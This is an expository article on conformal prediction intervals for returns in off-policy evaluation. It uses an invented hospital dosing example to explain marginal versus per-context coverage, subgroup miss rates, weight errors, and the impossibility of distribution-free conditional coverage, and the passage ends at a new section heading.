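# Marginal coverage and per-context safety in conformal prediction intervals for returns

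## What does a 90 percent conformal interval for a return promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that puts a margin of error around a model's predictions. An analyst takes any predictive model, measures how far off it was on held-out observations, and uses those errors to build a range that should contain the next observation with a chosen probability, usually 90 percent. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the technique from the late 1990s. Its main attraction is that it needs few assumptions. The probability holds for any sample size, any distribution of the data and any model, though a bad model produces a wide range.

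Two research groups applied conformal prediction to off-policy evaluation, which means judging a new decision rule from data produced under an old one. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) covers problems with a single decision. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) also covers sequences of decisions. It is intended for applications such as precision medicine, where the question is how a particular patient will fare.

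Suppose a hospital has years of records from patients on a blood-thinning drug. Doctors set each patient's dose once a month for six months, high or low. One patient's six months are an *episode*. The *return* is the total that an episode adds up to, and here it is a cost: the number of days the patient spends in hospital. The *context*, written X, is whatever the doctors know before the first dose, such as age, kidney function and earlier bleeds. A policy is a rule, possibly with an element of chance, for picking the dose. The doctors' old habits are the *behaviour policy*, since they produced the records. A new dosing rule that the hospital is considering is the *target policy*. Trying the new rule on patients just to see what happens could harm them, so the hospital wants an answer from the records: for a patient with this context, what range of hospital days should it expect under the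 target policy? (All figures for this hospital are invented.)

### From past errors to an interval

It is easiest to leave the new policy aside for a moment and suppose that the doctors will dose the next patient as they dosed all the others. The usual procedure is split conformal prediction. In the version that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give in their textbook, it has four steps:

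1. Split the records into two parts. Use one part to fit a model f̂ that predicts the return from the context.
2. The other part is the *calibration set*, with n episodes. For each of them compute a *score*, a number for how badly the observed return fits the model's prediction. The simplest score is the absolute error, |y − f̂(x)|.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where α is the miss rate the analyst will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q̂.
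4. For a new patient with context x, report every return whose score is at most q̂. With the absolute error, that is the interval from f̂(x) − q̂ to f̂(x) + q̂.

With 19 calibration episodes and α = 0.1, the position is ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18, so q̂ is the 18th smallest score, which is the second largest. If that score is 9 days, the largest is 21 days, and the model predicts 14 days for the new patient, the interval runs from 5 to 23 days.

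A finite 90 percent interval requires at least nine calibration episodes. With eight, the position is ⌈0.9 × 9⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score. The convention is then to set q̂ to infinity, so the interval contains every possible return.

The absolute error gives every patient an interval of the same width, which is a poor fit if frail patients' outcomes vary far more than healthy patients' do. An analyst can instead divide the error by an estimate of the spread at each context, or estimate a low and a high quantile of the return for each context and score a return by how far it falls outside them. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method. The choice affects how wide each patient's interval is, but the 90 percent coverage holds for all of these scores.

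### Why the 18th score gives 90 percent

The argument assumes *exchangeability*. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool.

We assume that the new patient's episode and the 19 calibration episodes are exchangeable, and that no two of their 20 scores are equal. The model was fitted on other records, so the score is a fixed function with respect to these 20 episodes, and their scores are exchangeable too. The new patient's score therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of taking each rank, from smallest to largest.

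If the new score is among the 18 smallest of the 20, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so it is below q̂, the 18th smallest calibration score, and the interval contains the return. If it ranks 19th or 20th, at least 18 calibration scores lie below it, so it exceeds q̂ and the interval misses the return. All 20 ranks are equally likely, so the interval contains the return with probability 18/20, which is exactly 90 percent.

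In general the probability is ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise this probability. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of f̂ or the shape of the cost distribution.

The assumption is easy to break by accident, though. Suppose an analyst fits two models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. The calibration episodes then helped to choose the score and the new episode did not, so the 20 scores are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee lapses. (Choosing between the models on the first part of the records would have been fine.)

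The same rule can also be written in a form that generalizes. This form assigns a probability mass of 1/20 to each of the 19 calibration scores and places the last 1/20 at infinity to represent the new patient's unseen score. The 90 percent quantile of this distribution, the smallest value with at least 90 percent of the mass at or below it, is again the 18th smallest score.

### When the policy changes

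Under the target policy, the new patient's episode comes from a different distribution than the records. The mix of arriving patients stays the same, but the doses change, which changes the distribution of hospital days for a given patient. So the 20 scores are no longer exchangeable.

The remedy is to reweight the records. The *policy weight* of a return y from context x is

w(x,y) = (probability of y from x under the target policy) / (probability of y from x under the behaviour policy),

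with densities in place of probabilities when the return is continuous. A weight of 2 means that the new policy makes this outcome twice as likely for this kind of patient.

With a single decision, the weight follows from the probability of each dose under each policy and the distribution of outcomes after each dose. For longer episodes, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, derive the weight from a product of ratios. Each decision in a recorded episode contributes one ratio, the target policy's probability of the dose given divided by the behaviour policy's. The probabilities of the patient's responses cancel because they are the same under both policies. The weight w(x,y) is the average of this product over behaviour-policy episodes that start at x and end with return y. The spread of these products grows quickly with the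 number of decisions. If the doctors chose the high dose half the time and the new rule chooses it 80 percent of the time, a record with six high doses has a product of 1.6⁶, about 17, and one with six low doses has 0.4⁶, about 0.004.

The weights then replace the equal masses of 1/20. To test whether a candidate return y belongs in the interval for context x, Taufiq and colleagues give calibration episode i the mass

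w(Xᵢ,Yᵢ) / [w(X₁,Y₁) + … + w(Xₙ,Yₙ) + w(x,y)]

and place the remaining mass, which is w(x,y) over the same denominator, at infinity. The candidate goes into the interval if its score is no larger than the 90 percent quantile of this weighted distribution. The weight depends on y, so the threshold does too, and the analyst has to run through a grid of candidate values where the standard method needs one computation. (The set that results can in principle have gaps.)

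If ten of the 19 episodes have weight 0.5 and nine have weight 1.5, and a candidate value of 30 days also has weight 1.5, the weights sum to 20 and the mass at infinity is 7.5 percent. If the episode with the largest score has weight 1.5, it holds another 7.5 percent, which leaves 85 percent for the lowest 18 scores. The 90 percent quantile then moves from the 18th score, 9 days, to the 19th, 21 days. The candidate is 16 days from the prediction of 14, so the standard interval excludes it and the weighted one includes it.

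If a candidate's own weight puts more than 10 percent of the mass at infinity, the threshold is infinite and the interval includes the candidate whatever its score. This happens when w(x,y) exceeds a ninth of the summed calibration weights, which is a little over 2 here. The records therefore cannot rule out outcomes that the new policy makes much more common than the old one did.

The proof adapts the rank argument, following a 2019 result by Tibshirani and colleagues for changes in the population of contexts. Suppose we know the 20 pairs of context and return but not which pair is the new patient's. If the policy had not changed, each pair would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the new one. With a change, the likelihood that pair i is the new one is its probability under the target policy times the probabilities of the other 19 under the behaviour policy. This equals w(xᵢ,yᵢ) times the behaviour-policy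 probabilities of all 20 pairs, whose product is the same whichever pair is new. So the new pair is pair i with probability proportional to its weight, and the new score is a draw from the weighted distribution of the 20 scores. A draw from a distribution falls at or below its 90 percent quantile at least 90 percent of the time, and moving the new score's own mass to infinity does not change whether that score falls at or below the quantile. Averaging over all possible sets of 20 pairs shows that, with known weights, the interval contains the return with probability at least 1 − α.

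Two conditions are important when using old patient records. The first is *overlap*, which means that if a range of returns has zero probability from a given context under the behaviour policy, it must also have zero probability under the target policy. Suppose the doctors never gave the high dose to patients with failing kidneys, and the high dose would cause long stays that no such patient has ever had. Weighting those stays would require dividing by zero, and no reweighting of the records can produce them. Zhang and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that every available treatment has a probability bounded away from zero in every context. The second condition is that there are no unmeasured confounders. If doctors gave the low dose to patients who looked unwell, and nobody recorded that, then the outcomes after low doses don't reliably show what low doses do.

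In practice the analyst has to estimate the weights. Write ŵ for the estimate and rescale it so that it averages 1 over the behaviour policy's episodes, as the true weight does. The loss term is

Δ_w = ½ E|ŵ(X,Y) − w(X,Y)|,

with the expectation over the behaviour policy's episodes. Taufiq and colleagues prove that the interval built with ŵ contains the return with probability at least 1 − α − Δ_w, provided the estimated weights are not too heavy-tailed. The reasoning is short. The estimate ŵ is the exact weight for some other, imaginary distribution of episodes, and for that distribution the interval has its full 90 percent. The largest gap between the probabilities that the imaginary and the true distribution give to any event is Δ_w, so coverage can fall by at most that much.

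An analyst who ignores the policy change in effect sets ŵ = 1 everywhere. If the true weight is 1.5 for half of the old episodes and 0.5 for the other half, Δ_w is 0.25 and the guaranteed coverage drops from 90 to 65 percent, though actual coverage may well be higher. Δ_w depends on the true weights, so the analyst cannot compute it from the data, but Foffano and colleagues bound it for problems with finitely many start states and returns. Their bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training episodes in the rarest combination of start state and return, and grows with the range of the action-probability products. This range can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

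Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating the distribution of outcomes by drawing an artificial dose for each decision in the records and keeping only the episodes in which every artificial dose matches the real one. The odds of drawing each dose are proportional to the target policy's probability divided by the behaviour policy's. The returns of the remaining episodes have the target policy's distribution for each context, and a weight that depends only on the context corrects the mix of patients. If the hospital had assigned doses by a lottery with known odds, this would give the full guarantee at any sample size. With estimated dosing probabilities, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. The method needs a lot of data. With the 50 and 80 percent probabilities above, each decision eliminates half of the remaining episodes and 1 in 64 survives all six, so keeping 19 calibration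 episodes takes about 1,200 recorded ones.

### What the 90 percent averages over

The model and the weights are fixed once they have been estimated from the first part of the records. Three things remain random: which episodes are in the calibration set, which patient arrives next (the context), and how that patient's six months turn out (the course of the episode). The guarantee is a probability over all three together, so it is a guarantee of *marginal coverage*. Fixing one of them gives a different quantity. Below, C(X) is the interval for context X, and the pair (X,Y) comes from the target policy.

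| Kind of coverage | Quantity | Fixed | Open to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | P(Y ∈ C(X)) | neither calibration set nor context | calibration set, context, course of the episode |
| Per-context | P(Y ∈ C(X), given X = x) | the context | calibration set, course of the episode |
| Calibration-conditional | P(Y ∈ C(X), given the calibration set) | the calibration set | context, course of the episode |

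A patient who asks about "people like me" is asking about per-context coverage. Marginal coverage averages per-context coverage over all the patients who might arrive, so coverage for some kinds of patient can be well below 90 percent. Two intermediate notions are *group-conditional coverage*, which averages within each group the analyst names in advance, and *localized coverage*, which averages over contexts close to the patient's own.

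If the hospital calibrates once and then uses the same intervals for years, the coverage it gets is the calibration-conditional coverage. For the standard method with independent episodes and no change of policy, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of this coverage when there are no ties and (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number. With 19 calibration episodes, it is a Beta(18, 2) distribution, whose average is the advertised 90 percent. But about 42 percent of calibration sets produce intervals with true coverage below 90 percent, and about 8 percent produce intervals with true coverage below 80 percent. With 999 episodes, the standard deviation falls to about one percentage point. Taufiq and colleagues left the corresponding question open for data from a different policy.

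### One patient's cost, the average cost, and the safety limit

A conformal interval for a return is a prediction interval for one episode. If individual outcomes vary widely, the interval stays wide however many records are collected. Much of the older work on off-policy evaluation instead estimates a policy's *expected* return, the average over many episodes, and a confidence interval for that average shrinks towards a single number as records accumulate. Papers do not always distinguish the two. Foffano and colleagues describe their target as the policy's value function, which is an expectation, but Y in their calibration data and proofs is the summed reward of a single trajectory.

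The expected return can lie outside a valid interval. Suppose the return is the number of days a patient spends in hospital. Among patients with some context, 95 percent stay between 2 and 6 days, averaging 4, and the other 5 percent stay 150. The interval from 2 to 6 contains the return 95 percent of the time, but the expected return is 11.3 days.

A *miss* is an episode whose return falls outside its interval. A *violation* is an episode whose cost exceeds a safety limit, say 30 days in hospital. For the patient whose interval is 5 to 23 days, a 2-day stay is a miss, even though it is a good outcome. A 26-day stay is a miss but not a violation, and a 60-day stay is both. If a frailer patient has an interval of 0 to 35 days and stays 33, that is a violation but not a miss. So keeping misses under 10 percent does not guarantee the same for violations. If the new policy were dangerous and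 the intervals correctly extended far past 30 days, half of the patients could exceed the limit while the miss rate stayed under 10 percent.

The standard guarantee also doesn't specify how many misses are costs below the interval and how many are costs above it. An analyst can limit each kind to 5 percent by using separate quantiles of the scores for the lower and upper ends, and Foffano and colleagues prove the 90 percent guarantee for a weighted version of this construction. Alternatively, the analyst can allot the whole 10 percent to the upper side by using the score y − f̂(x), which turns the interval into an upper bound on the patient's cost. Every miss is then a cost above that patient's own bound, but the bound may be 12 days for one patient and 50 for another, while the safety limit is 30 for both.

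## How can misses pile up in particular start states or users?

The 90 percent guarantee allows one miss in ten episodes and doesn't restrict which patients those misses affect. With 999 calibration episodes, no ties and no change of policy, the standard method's overall coverage is exactly 90 percent, so if coverage is higher than that for some kinds of patient, it must be lower for others.

### How large can a group's miss rate be?

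Take any group of contexts, such as patients over 80, and let p be its share of the patients who will arrive. Write m for the miss rate within the group and m′ for the miss rate among everyone else. The overall miss rate is the weighted average of the two, and the guarantee keeps it at or below α:

p·m + (1 − p)·m′ ≤ α.

The second term cannot be negative, so p·m ≤ α, and therefore

m ≤ min(1, α/p).

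*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) uses this inequality to prove a lemma about coverage within subgroups. At α = 0.1, the miss rate can be at most 20 percent in a group with half of the patients, 50 percent in a group with a fifth of them, and 100 percent in a group with a tenth. The hospital's intervals could therefore be wrong for every patient in that last group and still meet the guarantee, provided they were never wrong for anyone else. The bound doesn't limit the miss rate in smaller groups either, and the intervals can be wrong for everyone in several such groups at once if the groups' shares add up to no more than a tenth.

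Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. If the doctor's ranges are right 95 percent of the time on average, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage among older patients is high enough above 95 percent to compensate. By the bound, this can only happen if patients under 25 are at most 5 percent of the clinic's patients. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, gives a milder example, with 99 percent coverage on easy inputs and 50 percent on hard ones. Overall coverage is still at least 90 percent if hard inputs are no more than about 18 percent of the total. *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (2021) makes the same point about a demographic minority, whose low coverage can be offset by the majority's high coverage.

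### An example with two kinds of patient

An ordinary calibration can come close to the worst case described by the bound. Suppose the model correctly predicts every patient's mean number of hospital days, and actual stays are normally distributed around that mean. The standard deviation is 1 day for the 90 percent of patients who are steady and 10 days for the 10 percent who are frail. (Real stays can't be negative, so the normal distribution is only an approximation.) The policy does not change, the score is the absolute error, and the calibration set is large enough that q̂ is practically equal to the 90 percent quantile of the scores.

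Every interval then has the same half-width h. A steady patient's error is a standard normal variable Z, and a frail patient's error is 10 times such a variable, so it is within h when |Z| ≤ h/10. The half-width solves

0.9 × P(|Z| ≤ h) + 0.1 × P(|Z| ≤ h/10) = 0.9,

which gives h ≈ 2.32 days. To check this:

- For steady patients, P(|Z| ≤ 2.32) ≈ 0.980, which contributes 0.9 × 0.980 = 0.882.
- For frail patients, P(|Z| ≤ 0.232) ≈ 0.183, which contributes 0.1 × 0.183 = 0.018.

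Overall coverage is 0.900, as required, but the intervals contain the return for 98 percent of steady patients and only 18 percent of frail ones. Frail patients are 10 percent of the population and account for 0.1 × 81.7 ≈ 8.2 of the 10 percentage points of misses. Steady patients account for the other 1.8.

Misses can pile up in one group because the method computes a single q̂ from a pooled list of scores. It doesn't require the intervals to cover the cases with the largest tenth of scores, and most of those cases come from frail patients.

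The frail patients' intervals are also misleading about safety. If the model predicts 25 days for a frail patient, the interval runs from 22.7 to 27.3 days, entirely below the safety limit of 30, but the true probability that this patient stays more than 30 days is P(Z > 0.5), or about 31 percent. A hospital that used the new rule only when the whole interval was under the limit would use it for this patient. Selecting episodes by their intervals also causes other problems.

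An upper bound on cost does somewhat better, because a short stay no longer counts as a miss and half of frail patients have shorter stays than predicted. With the score y − f̂(x), the bound is f̂(x) + 1.54 days. Frail patients exceed it 44 percent of the time and now account for 4.4 of the 10 percentage points of misses.

The frail patients' share matters too. This table repeats the two-sided calculation for other shares.

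| Share of frail patients | Half-width (days) | Coverage, steady | Coverage, frail | Miss rate, frail | Largest miss rate the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.88 | 94% | 15% | 85% | 100% |
| 10% | 2.32 | 98% | 18% | 82% | 100% |
| 20% | 6.74 | over 99.9% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 12.8 | over 99.9% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

At 20 percent and above, steady patients have practically no misses, and the frail patients' miss rate equals the bound α/p to the precision shown. Standard split conformal prediction therefore reaches the bound, without contrived intervals, when one group's outcomes are much more variable than everyone else's.

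An analyst would not notice the problem from the average width of the intervals either. Half-widths that gave each kind of patient exactly 90 percent coverage would be 1.64 days for the steady and 16.4 for the frail, or 3.1 days on average. The constant half-width of 2.32 days is smaller, so an analyst who compares methods by marginal coverage and average width will prefer it, despite its uneven coverage. Raising the overall coverage to 99 percent protects the frail patients, because their miss rate can then be at most α/p = 0.01/0.1, or 10 percent. But it requires a half-width of 16.4 days for everybody, seven times the original.

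### Where the unevenness comes from

The model's predictions in this example are as good as they can be, so the uneven misses come entirely from the constant interval width. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, observe that split conformal intervals often fail to adapt to the context, which is a problem when some contexts are noisier than others. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) identifies the single width as the weakness that led researchers to develop locally adaptive versions.

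A simulation in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) isolates the effect of unequal variance, using a target miss rate of 20 percent. When the outcome's variance was the same in every context, split conformal prediction with the absolute error as its score missed close to 20 percent of the time in each one. When one region of contexts had a much higher variance, the method missed more often there, which allowed narrower intervals. Scaling the error by its estimated spread reduces this problem to the extent that the estimates are good.

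A poor model can produce the same pattern even if the noise is equal everywhere. Suppose every patient's stay has a standard deviation of 1 day, but the first part of the records had few patients with failing kidneys, and the model predicts 4 days too few for them. If they are a tenth of all patients, the 90 percent half-width is about 2.6 days. The intervals then contain the return for 99 percent of the other patients but only about 8 percent of the kidney patients, and nearly all of the kidney patients' misses are stays longer than the upper end. In principle, the kidney patients are no harder to predict than anyone else. More records would fix the model, but they wouldn't make the frail patients' stays less variable. The two problems can look alike in a list of calibration scores, and poor predictions are more likely for a rare group because the model has learned less about it.

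Skewed returns can also concentrate misses in one group. Suppose 90 percent of patients never have a serious bleed, the other 10 percent each have an even chance of one, and a bleed always means more than 60 days in hospital. Serious bleeds then occur in 5 percent of episodes. The guarantee allows up to 10 percent of episodes to be misses, so the intervals need not contain any of the bleeds. If the model predicts an ordinary stay for everyone and ordinary stays are equally predictable in both groups, the bleeds have the largest scores and q̂ is the 90/95 quantile of the ordinary scores. Coverage is then 94.7 percent for patients who never bleed and half that, 47 percent, for those at risk. All the bleeds are misses and violate the 30-day limit.

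The calibration set may contain no examples of rarer disasters. If one episode in 100 is a disaster, a set of 19 calibration episodes includes none about 83 percent of the time. The marginal guarantee still holds, but the analyst then cannot tell from the scores how bad a disaster would be.

A method can also come close to its average coverage target while doing badly on uncommon outcomes. In an experiment by Taufiq and colleagues on recommending websites, the outcome was a relevance grade from 0 to 4. Overall coverage was 89.6 percent against a 90 percent target, but coverage for outcomes with grade 1 was 52.6 percent. The four less common grades made up 22 percent of the test cases and, going by the reported rates, about three fifths of the misses. These figures break coverage down by outcome, not by context, so we can't tell from them which users had poor coverage.

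### What a change of policy adds

With a new policy, errors in the estimated weights lower the guaranteed coverage by Δ_w, a loss that *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives for weighted conformal prediction in general. This loss is itself an average over contexts. If the contexts fall into groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are half the average absolute weight errors within each group, then

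Δ_w = p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + …

The shares are the same under both policies because the mix of arriving patients doesn't change. A Δ_w of 0.02 lowers the overall guarantee only from 90 to 88 percent. But if the weights are exact for nine tenths of patients, all of the error falls on the remaining tenth, where it is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2.

Suppose the true weight in that tenth is 1.4 for the longer half of the old stays and 0.6 for the shorter half, but the estimate is 1 for both. Under the new policy, 70 percent of these patients have what used to be a long stay, while the hospital's calibration assumes 50 percent. The weight error is 0.4 throughout the group, and the group's coverage can be lower by up to half that, or 20 percentage points, than it would be if the estimated weights were correct. This limit holds when the estimated weights average 1 within the group, as they do here. The error also loosens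 the group bound from α/p to (α + Δ_w)/p.

Weight errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across contexts. Where the two policies choose the same doses, the weight is 1 and there is little room for error. The errors arise where the new policy acts differently, and in those contexts the records hold few examples of what it would do. The bound on Δ_w by Foffano and colleagues reflects this, since it depends on the number of training episodes in the rarest combination of start state and return. If doctors gave kidney patients the high dose 2 percent of the time and the new rule gives it 80 percent of the time, overlap formally holds, but almost all the hospital's evidence about the new treatment of these patients comes from a handful of episodes.

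The mix of patients may also change when the new policy goes into use, for example if other hospitals start to refer their frail patients. Suppose the share of frail patients in the two-type example rises from 10 to 30 percent while the half-width stays at 2.32 days. Coverage for each type stays the same, but overall coverage drops to 0.7 × 0.980 + 0.3 × 0.183, or 74 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the threshold is too low when contexts with small scores are over-represented in the calibration data. The context weights from Tibshirani and colleagues' *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) correct overall coverage when the change in the mix is known. Here they raise the half-width to about 9.7 days, which brings overall coverage back to 90 percent and coverage for frail patients to 67 percent.

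### Infinite intervals and silent misses

The weighted method does have a built-in warning for outcomes on which the records provide too little evidence. It gives a candidate return an infinite threshold when that return's share of the total weight exceeds α, which happens when its weight w(x,y) is more than α/(1 − α) times the sum of the calibration weights. When weights depend only on the context, as in Tibshirani and colleagues' method, all returns from x have the same weight, so the entire interval is infinite if any return meets this condition. Policy weights also depend on the return, so the interval is infinite if the condition holds for all sufficiently long stays.

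An infinite interval is obviously useless for planning. It also never misses, so it raises the marginal average and allows more misses elsewhere. If a fifth of patients get infinite intervals, the guarantee can still hold with a miss rate of 12.5 percent among the rest.

A large calibration set can suppress the warning that an infinite threshold gives. True weights average 1 over the old policy's episodes, so across n calibration episodes they sum to roughly n. At α = 0.1, a candidate's weight must exceed about 2 to make the threshold infinite with 19 episodes, and about 111 with 1,000.

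Suppose the kidney patients from the earlier example now receive a single dose that lasts for all six months. The calibration set has 1,000 episodes, 100 of them from kidney patients, and two of these 100 received the high dose. The old and new policies agree for the other 900 episodes. Suppose also that the high dose makes kidney patients' stays so long that the dose can be inferred from the length of a stay. A long stay in this group then has weight 0.80/0.02 = 40, and a short one has weight 0.20/0.98, about 0.2. The calibration weights sum to 900 + 2 × 40 + 98 × 0.2, which is about 1,000.

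A common check on weights like these is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted episodes that a weighted set is equivalent to. It is 244 for the whole calibration set, which looks adequate, but only 3 for the 100 kidney patients alone.

A new kidney patient arrives, gets the high dose and has a long stay. This return has weight 40, which is 40/1,040, or 3.8 percent, of the total. That is below 10 percent, so the threshold is finite. The two recorded long stays probably have the largest scores, since the model was trained on records with hardly any such stays. The other 998 episodes hold 920/1,040, or 88.5 percent, of the weight, so the 90 percent quantile is the smaller of the two long-stay scores. The new patient's score has a 1 in 3 chance of being the smallest of the three, so the interval misses two thirds of the long stays. Coverage for kidney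 patients is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/3, or 47 percent. If short stays in this group are as predictable as other patients' stays, marginal coverage is about 93 percent, above its target.

All the weights are exact, and no interval is infinite. If the hospital had calibrated on the 100 kidney patients alone, the new patient's share of the weight would have been 40/140, or 29 percent, and the interval would have been infinite for every long stay. The pooled calibration has just as few relevant records, but the 900 other patients' episodes keep its intervals finite, so the shortage doesn't show.

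Estimated weights make silent misses more likely, because the warning then depends on the estimate. Foffano and colleagues point out that when the policies differ over long horizons, most products of action-probability ratios are close to zero and a few are extremely large. They note that most function approximators trained on such data learn to output zero. If the estimated weights for long stays are near zero, hardly any mass goes to infinity or to the long stays already in the records. The interval can then be finite, narrow and wrong about the patients whose treatment has changed most.

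Taufiq and colleagues compared true and estimated weights in a simulation with a continuous action, using target policies whose average action was progressively further from the old policy's. At a shift of two standard deviations, coverage was 96 percent with true weights and 60 percent when the shift was ignored, against a target of 90 percent. When the policies overlapped very little, the weight estimates became so poor that coverage with them fell below the target, although true weights still reached it. A hospital with old records would normally have only estimated weights.

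## Why can no method guarantee coverage at every start state?

If the hospital knew that frail patients were the problem, it could calibrate their intervals separately. Usually nobody knows in advance which patients' intervals will miss most often. A cautious hospital might therefore ask for 90 percent coverage at every context, without assuming anything about how returns depend on contexts. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that unless the same contexts keep recurring, a method can guarantee this only by giving useless intervals.

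### The theorem

An *atom* is a context with positive probability. If 3 percent of the hospital's patients have exactly the same recorded features, that combination of features is an atom. If the context includes a continuous variable, such as kidney function measured to unlimited precision, no exact value has positive probability, so there are no atoms.

Let C be any procedure that takes n recorded episodes and a new context and returns a set of possible returns. It need not be a conformal method, and n includes the episodes used to fit the model. C has *distribution-free per-context coverage* if, for every possible joint distribution of contexts and returns,

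P(Y ∈ C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α

at every context x, except perhaps for a collection of contexts with total probability zero. In the version of the theorem that Angelopoulos and colleagues give, any such procedure also satisfies

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α for every context x and every return y,

whenever the distribution of contexts has no atoms.

The small y in the second formula stands for any value, however implausible, rather than the patient's actual return, and the probability is over the record sets that the hospital might have collected. For a steady patient with a predicted stay of 14 days, the actual stay will almost certainly be within four days of that. The patient's set must still include a stay of 170 days for at least 90 percent of those record sets. Split conformal prediction with a half-width of 2.32 days would almost never include 170 days, so it does not have this kind of coverage.

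One procedure with distribution-free per-context coverage ignores the records and tosses a biased coin. It reports every possible return with probability 90 percent and the empty set otherwise, so the reported set contains each patient's return exactly 90 percent of the time, whatever the context. According to the theorem, every procedure with this kind of coverage must include each possible return at least 90 percent of the time.

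The theorem holds for every distribution without atoms, including the easiest ones. A method that guarantees coverage in every context therefore has to give uninformative sets everywhere, even when returns are well behaved.

### Two worlds with the same records

The proof compares the original world with one in which a very rare kind of patient has a different outcome. It works for any context x and any return y. For example, x could be a 62-year-old with one exact kidney reading, and y a stay of 170 days.

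1. In the altered world, a new patient comes from the original population with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, the patient has exactly the context x and stays exactly 170 days.
2. Patients from the original population have probability zero of matching x exactly, because x is not an atom. So in the altered world, anyone with context x stays 170 days (with probability 1).
3. In the altered world x has positive probability, so the guarantee cannot leave it out as an exception. The set C(x) must therefore contain 170 days with probability at least 1 − α.
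4. The chance that any of the n records comes from one of the added patients is at most nε. If none does, the records have the same distribution as in the original world. The probability that C(x) contains 170 days depends only on the records, so it differs between the two worlds by at most nε.
5. In the original world, C(x) therefore contains 170 days with probability at least 1 − α − nε. This is true for every positive ε, so the probability is at least 1 − α.

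With 1,000 records and an ε of one in a million, nε is 0.001 and the set must contain 170 days with probability at least 0.899. If ε is one in a billion, this lower bound rises to 0.899999. Collecting more records doesn't help, because for any n there is an ε small enough that the records would almost never include an added patient.

The same argument works for every other x and y. Each alteration belongs to a different possible world. The guarantee has to hold in all of these worlds, and the records can't show which one the hospital is in.

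### What the theorem means for returns

The expected length of the set at x is the integral of P(y ∈ C(x)) over all possible returns y. If returns lie between 0 and 100 and α = 0.1, this probability is at least 0.9 throughout the range, so the expected length is at least 90. The coin toss gives an expected length of exactly 90. Cutting the range into ten equal pieces and leaving out one at random always gives a set of length 90, which contains no information about the patient.

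If returns have no upper limit, the same calculation for the range from 0 to m gives an expected length of at least 0.9m. Since m can be as large as we like, the expected length is infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the stronger result that the set itself has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. On average, the set leaves out at most 0.1m of the range from 0 to m. If its total length is at most a, it leaves out at least m − a of that range. By Markov's inequality, the probability of leaving out that much is at most 0.1m/(m − a), which falls to 0.1 as m grows. This holds for every a, so the set has finite length with probability at most 10 percent.

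The hospital's returns are bounded, because nobody can spend more than about 183 days in hospital in six months. To guarantee coverage for every patient, a method would have to set the upper bound on a patient's days in hospital at 183 for at least 90 percent of record sets. An interval entirely below the 30-day safety limit excludes 183, so at most 10 percent of record sets could give a particular patient such an interval. This applies to steady patients, who may have no real chance of staying 30 days, as well as to frail ones.

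Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the 90 percent figure differently, by treating a prediction set as a statistical test that rejects every return outside the set. Coverage of 90 percent means the test rejects a patient's actual return at most 10 percent of the time.

The expected length of C(x) also determines how often this test rejects a random number. If we draw a number uniformly between 0 and 100, independently of the records, the probability that it lands in C(x) is the expected length divided by 100. If the expected length is 40, the test rejects the number 60 percent of the time. Now suppose that returns at x are uniform between 0 and 100 and nothing else changes. Since x is not an atom, the records have the same distribution as before. The random number is now distributed as a return from x, so the test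 may reject it at most 10 percent of the time, and the expected length must be at least 90.

This argument uses a general bound that Charles Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Lucien Le Cam. A test's power (its probability of correctly rejecting) can exceed its permitted rate of false rejections by at most the difference between the distributions it compares, which is zero here. Tibshirani and colleagues need no added patients because they require coverage at every context in the support (the smallest closed set of contexts with total probability 1), whereas the earlier version allows exceptions with probability zero. Their bound also holds at any context that is not an atom, even if other contexts are atoms.

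### Why a single decision is enough

Both proofs use only pairs of a context and a return, and neither involves time or a change of policy. The records consist of such pairs when each episode is a single decision and the target policy is the same as the behaviour policy. Every policy weight is then exactly 1, so the weights don't need to be estimated and overlap holds automatically.

A method that guaranteed per-context coverage for every off-policy problem would have to guarantee it in this simplest case, and the theorem rules that out for useful intervals. The same limit applies to a method that works only for six monthly doses, because a problem with one decision can be written as one with six in which the last five doses have no effect. It also applies when the doctors' exact dosing probabilities are known. Those probabilities give how often patients at x receive each dose, but the proofs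 rely on not knowing what happens to those patients afterwards.

### Protecting every group above a minimum size

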